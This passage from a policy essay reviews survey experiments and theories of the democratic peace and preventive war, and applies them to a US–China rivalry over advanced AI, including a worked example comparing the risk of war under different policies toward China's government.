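Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* looked for an aversion to preventive war among Americans and found only a partial one. In a poll before the Iraq war, 66% preferred deterrence and 25% preventive war. In November 2003, 76% agreed that the United States should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. Support for preventive war rose dramatically when questions described a specific danger, although a fair portion of the public and of Congress still considered it illegitimate. Silverstone wrote that Iraq would be the first preventive war a democracy had fought, which leaves out Israel in 1956.

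People may therefore reject preventive war in principle but accept it against an enemy they fear. A question about stopping "China's superintelligence" would concern a feared enemy rather than the general principle.

### Whom the public would attack

In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Tomz and Weeks tested whether voters are less willing to attack a democracy. In 2010, they surveyed 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States. Each person read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons, and they randomly varied whether that country was a democracy. They also varied other facts, such as whether it was an ally, so that respondents would not have to guess these from its type of government. They then asked respondents whether they would support a strike on the country's nuclear sites.

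*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Bell and Quek 2018) reports a similar experiment in China. The scenario described a hypothetical country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and could then use missiles against China. The country had refused all requests to stop its nuclear program, and its conventional forces were half as strong as China's.

| Survey | Support for striking a non-democracy | Support for striking a democracy | Difference |
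|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Tomz and Weeks | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| United States, Tomz and Weeks | 53% | 42% | 11 points |
| China, Bell and Quek | 39% | 33% | 6 points |

On the leading side, 53% of Americans said they would support attacking a non-democracy, even though the target in the scenario had not attacked anyone. Tomz and Weeks found that people were more reluctant to attack a democracy mainly because they thought it less threatening and thought attacking it more immoral. Expected losses and the chance of failure mattered much less. China is not a democracy, so Americans lack that reason to think it harmless, and public opinion would restrain a president much less than it would in a dispute with France.

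The Chinese result is more surprising. The difference was smaller than in the other two countries, but about as large as the effect of learning that the target was China's ally. It rose slightly, to between six and seven points, among people who had clearly understood the scenario. Trade had almost no effect. Bell and Quek also checked whether Chinese respondents had a different idea of democracy. People who spoke a foreign language, had travelled abroad or had other foreign ties showed similar or smaller effects, which counts against that explanation.

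The Chinese public might be slightly more reluctant to attack the United States because it is a democracy. This is the closest the literature comes to a democratic peace between an autocracy and a democracy, but the difference is only six people in a hundred, and the scenario involved a weaker country that could not yet retaliate. Bell and Quek point out that the result also makes it harder to explain the democratic peace by voters' preferences. If people in an autocracy have the same preferences, the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in whether leaders have to listen to the public.

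In *Separate but Unequal* (2024), Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy reanalysed the data from Tomz and Weeks and instead attributed the effect to ethnocentrism and race, because people may picture a democracy as a country whose inhabitants resemble them. If this is right, Americans might extend little of the usual goodwill even to a democratic China.

Leaders take some account of these opinions. In a 2020 study, Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave members of the Israeli parliament a fictional crisis and varied the information about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they expected serious consequences for defying it. But a survey of this kind measures opinion before anyone has tried to change it. A president could describe a Chinese AI project as an immediate threat, or order a covert attack that the public would learn about only if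 it failed.

Voters can also punish a leader for holding back. In a model by Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, the leader of a full democracy loses the typical voter's support by attacking a country that is not hostile, but risks losing office by not standing up to a hostile one. So elections restrain a president only while voters think China is not hostile. Their view of China would depend heavily on what politicians and companies told them.

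### Satisfaction with the existing order

In 1996, Douglas Lemke and William Reed proposed a different explanation based on Organski's power transition theory. For most of the last two centuries, the dominant state has been a democracy, first Britain and then the United States. Each set up rules that suited countries like itself, so other democracies have tended to be satisfied with them and have had little reason to fight.

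In this account, democracies keep the peace only because they are usually satisfied with their position. An autocracy content with its position could live peacefully beside a stronger democracy, as Saudi Arabia has with the United States, while a democracy with a serious grievance could be dangerous. No autocracy has led the world during the period for which good data exist, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace comes from democracy and how much from which state was leading.

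If Lemke and Reed are even partly right, the terms China would live under if America led in AI matter more than America's democratic system of government. China might be reasonably satisfied with an order that left the party in power and gave the country a large share of the benefits of AI, but it would not be satisfied with one that required it to give up AI surveillance and accept uncensored information. Even good terms would not solve the commitment problem.

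### A world of democracies and the way there

The democratic peace is most relevant to what might happen after the rivalry, if China and the other large autocracies became democracies. Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) gives a reason to expect peace among them to last. Citizens of one democracy gain little by conquering another, because conquest would not lower their taxes or improve their public services unless a larger government was much more efficient. Even then, both peoples would prefer to unite without fighting.

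Two autocrats who live off taxes can each profit from taking the other's subjects, so both have to arm. The expense makes them more willing to risk a war that might end it. By the same reasoning, a democracy facing an autocracy may want to change the autocracy's government so it can stop paying for deterrence, which gives the autocrat another reason to fear a stronger democratic neighbour.

Jervis doubted that more democracies would mean more peace. He called the evidence questionable at best, and asked whether a democratic Iraq that followed its people's wishes would give up its claim to Kuwait. The same question applies to China and Taiwan. Many Chinese citizens care about the island as much as the party does, and an elected government that let it go might soon lose office. But two democracies might compromise more easily, especially if Taiwan no longer had to fear rule by a dictatorship.

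A transition to democracy in China would probably be dangerous. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argue that countries becoming democracies are unusually prone to war, because their institutions are weak and politicians compete by appealing to nationalism. In Lucca and Sjöström's data for 1816 to 2000, limited democracies appear to be more aggressive than any other type of regime, including dictatorships, and not only during transitions. A China with contested elections, a strong army and a recent memory of falling behind in AI could be more aggressive than the present one.

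The hope of a democratic peace can become an argument for war. Mansfield writes in *Turbulent Transitions* that George W. Bush's strategy rested partly on the idea that American security might require preventive wars to replace dictatorships with democracies. Nobody proposes to do this to China, but a Chinese official who has read about Iraq has some reason to see the phrase "eternal 1991" as a threat.

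Pressing China to become a democracy could raise the risk of war with the United States for a time, even if success would later lower it. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of war is 1% a year now, and that pressing China would raise it to 3% a year for ten years and then, if it worked, lower it to 0.1% a year.

| Chance of at least one war within | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
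| Leave China's government alone | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| Press for a democratic China | 26% | 28% | 29% |

Pressing for democracy comes out ahead after about 33 years. The example favors this policy by assuming that the pressure succeeds. If it failed and the risk stayed at 3% a year, the chance of a war within 30 years would be about 60%. A nuclear war in the first decade would also do harm that later decades of peace could not make up for.

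The United States could reduce the risk of war by offering China a share in the benefits of AI without requiring it to change its government. Chinese leaders would then have less to fear from an American lead. But Amodei's coalition would have to postpone its goal of a world of democracies, perhaps indefinitely, and many of its supporters would see that as abandoning the Chinese people to a better-equipped dictatorship.
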